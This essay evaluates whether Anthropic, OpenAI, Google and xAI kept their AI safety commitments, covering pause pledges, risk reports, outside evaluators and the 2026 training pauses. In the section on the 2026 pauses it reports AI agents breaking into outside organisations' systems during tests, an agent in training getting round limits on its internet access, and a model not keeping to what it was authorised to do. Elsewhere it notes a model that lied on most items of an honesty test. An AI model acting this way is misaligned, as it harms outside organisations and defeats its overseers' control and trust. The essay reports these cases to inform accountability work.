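Anthropic's policy originally sorted models into AI safety levels, each with its required safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger the third level, because testers found that it might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic kept its promise to apply that level's safeguards, even though they included filters that annoyed some customers. Its 2023 policy had also promised to set out detailed warning signs for the fourth level in advance, but Anthropic hadn't done so. A spokesperson called that policy "outdated". Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also narrowed the third level's security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated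 insiders. The 2026 policy covers them again, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Anthropic removed its pause pledge before it had publicly declared that any model required one. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky, quoted in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, gave a less familiar reason: the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to this pressure.

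Karnofsky's argument is serious. If a bad test result can stop a company from selling its best product, the people who run the test have a strong reason to find nothing, and removing the penalty may make them more honest. But Anthropic could also have dealt with this conflict of interest by keeping its pledge to pause and letting an outsider decide whether a model had crossed the line, though that would not have resolved Kaplan's worry.

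The risk reports that replaced the pledge are due every three to six months, and Anthropic must also get senior approval for large advances in capability. Thezvi calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and says that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. So far Anthropic has kept this easier promise, publishing reports in February and August 2026. The second disclosed enough alarming facts that thezvi admitted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to expect little. METR (2026) reviewed the first in May and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated AI research, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey.

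Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies, also describes how Anthropic responded to SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate, much less detailed framework to comply with it, and kept its detailed scaling policy voluntary. Any company lawyer would probably have recommended this, since a company that is legally bound to follow a document has a reason to put little in it. But it meant that most of the promises the law could enforce were not the ones that set Anthropic apart.

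In July 2023, OpenAI promised the team that Jan Leike helped lead a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he said the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, and Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests. Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share would have shrunk as the company's total use grew. For example, if the promised amount came to 5 units a year, and OpenAI used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use annually, the team's share would fall from 5 percent to 0.6 percent by the fourth year. Outsiders couldn't check how much computing power the team received or how much the company used.

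Under its clause about rivals, OpenAI would loosen a requirement only after confirming that the risks had really changed, saying publicly what it was doing, and judging that the change didn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. This is more honest than a promise that nobody expects a company to keep under pressure. But it also shows careless rivals that they can lower OpenAI's standards by lowering their own, which is the reverse of a race to the top.

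A company can also avoid a commitment by interpreting it narrowly. According to Gallagher, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026, as high-risk for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's framework, that rating seemed to require safeguards against the model acting on its own aims. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it admitted it had no robust way to measure. Two outside critics, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, found the wording clear, but nobody had the authority to rule on its meaning before the release.

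The dispute over Google's lateness with Gemini 2.5 Pro was about whether an "experimental" release counted as a release. A similar dispute arose on 12 February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on one test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when performance increases materially, but a spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had done further tests, which it did not publish. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher takes this to suggest that users had been running the new model all along, which is a reasonable inference.

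xAI's fuller framework appeared six months after the deadline that companies had accepted in Seoul. It did contain a precise limit: xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model made for coding. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 percent. The precision of the limit let outsiders see that xAI had made an exception, but it didn't prevent the exception.

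### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work a few months after Anthropic dropped its pause pledge. In each case, AI agents had reached outside organisations' computer systems during tests.

OpenAI acted first. According to Reuters, it said on 7 August that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework, and it paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. Eleven days later it announced that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that it kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving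 our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August.

OpenAI paused work again in September, after an agent in training got round limits on its internet access. The company promised to pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported. It told the Associated Press that it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

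The companies had promised only some of this. OpenAI had committed in its framework since April 2025 to halt development of any model at the critical level until it had worked out adequate safeguards, so its halt on Astra in August looks like a kept promise. The halt was short, and OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, two days after classifying it as critical. It reserved the model's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of testers. Neither company seems to have promised the other pauses beforehand, and six months earlier Anthropic had dropped its only general pledge to pause.

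No law or regulator compelled the companies to stop, but they had little choice. A company whose agents have just broken into another organisation faces lawsuits and investigations if it carries on as before. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product. A careless company might therefore have paused too, so the pauses are weaker evidence of care than they appear. Still, each pause delayed new models, which matters more to a company that earns a larger share of its revenue from recent models. The episodes also show that a leading developer can stop for weeks and survive, which is evidence against the claim that competition makes pausing impossible.

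### The September essay and METR's findings

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote on 12 September that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His plan has three steps, as described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Each company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. The first step is the only one Anthropic committed to carrying out on its own, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* notes.

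According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times.

The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Earlier figures were lower because they left out Anthropic's unreleased models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 percent of it. On a simple reading, Anthropic's progress without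 that help would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before.

METR gave good reasons for caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Staff said in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* adds that METR conducted about 15 interviews and wrote roughly 100 pages, from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove anything, and METR could say only that Anthropic had done so. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid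 Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the full details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

The doubling doesn't prove that Amodei didn't mean what he wrote, because the measurement covers a year of work, nearly all of it before the essay, and METR stopped collecting data less than seven weeks afterwards. To return to its earlier pace, Anthropic would have to give up about half of its current speed, and nothing in the published findings suggests that it had begun to do so.

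The review also tested one of Anthropic's own statements. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

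Anthropic's policy has long treated a dramatic acceleration of AI research as a danger threshold. In 2025, NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported that the company would add security protections before releasing a model that accelerated research too much. Based on the report and the policy, METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. McCandlish said on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

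### Evaluators inside the companies

McCandlish described METR's review as separate from the embedded evaluators that Amodei had promised. Anthropic's first choice for that role was the consulting firm Accenture, which it named by early October. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for Accenture's work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The experiment in Gujarat supports their argument, since auditors there became more truthful once factories stopped choosing and paying them.

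Anthropic later made a much better arrangement with METR. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR can publish its assessments without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic may ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of how a model is built, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models. The arrangement still depends on Anthropic's consent, though withdrawing consent after an unfavourable report would embarrass the company.

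Altman had promised on the day of Amodei's essay that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access. The agreements it announced on 16 November provide for less. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes four short projects with agreed subjects:

- Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models work covertly against their developers.
- METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a narrower subject than it had proposed.
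- Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models used only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, which was the main job of the evaluators in Amodei's plan. Apollo's terms give it some protection because OpenAI may ask it to cut confidential information but may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI presented the projects as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's broader pledge.

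Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed see the agreements as a retreat from that pledge. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Whoever is right, the dismissals may lead other staff to tell evaluators less, which matters because evaluators without free access to documents depend on what staff say.

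### Which promises held

The table applies the five points for judging a commitment to each of these cases.

| Case | Cost when due | Costlier for a careless company? | Who could see it | How easily undone | Who verified | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Mostly low | Slightly | Anyone, except for security | Easily | Researchers, afterwards | Public evidence for about half |
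| Anthropic's third-level safeguards | Moderate | Yes | Users, in part | By rewriting the policy | Mostly Anthropic | Kept, with security narrowed |
| Anthropic's pause pledge | Very high | Yes | Anyone could read the policy | By rewriting it | Anthropic | Dropped |
| OpenAI's 20 percent | High | Probably | Staff | Easily | Nobody outside | Reportedly broken |
| OpenAI's release limits | High | Yes | Anyone could read the policy, but not all the tests | By rewriting it | OpenAI | Loosened |
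| Google's model reports | Low | Slightly | Anyone | By deciding what counts as a release | Journalists and campaigners | Late |
| xAI's framework and honesty limit | Low to moderate | Yes, for the limit | Anyone | By making exceptions | Campaigners | Late, then an exception |
| Pauses and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | High | Not clearly | Mostly insiders until announced | At the company's choice | Mostly the companies | Carried out, mostly without a prior promise |
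| METR's access at Anthropic | Low so far | Yes | METR can publish | By ending access, publicly | METR | Kept so far |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Low | Somewhat | Partly public | The projects expire | Four outside groups, within limits | Less than promised |

Companies mostly kept promises that required little sacrifice and that outsiders could check. Google and xAI both missed publicly visible commitments, but each had left itself room to decide whether the commitment applied. Companies did worst on promises that required a large sacrifice and let them judge their own compliance. Anthropic's third-level safeguards are the best counterexample. They required some sacrifice and Anthropic judged its own compliance, but its policy specified in advance which safeguards a model needed, and Anthropic could provide them without stopping work.

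Ten cases are too few to establish a general pattern, and people notice broken promises more than kept ones, so the true record may be somewhat better than it appears here. A promise that demands little of a company may also hold only because nothing has tested it yet. METR's access to Anthropic will create difficulties for the company if METR reports that a model needs safeguards Anthropic doesn't have. The dispute over how fast Anthropic's research is moving may be the first such test, because the company would have to accept an outsider's interpretation of its threshold or explain publicly why it did not.
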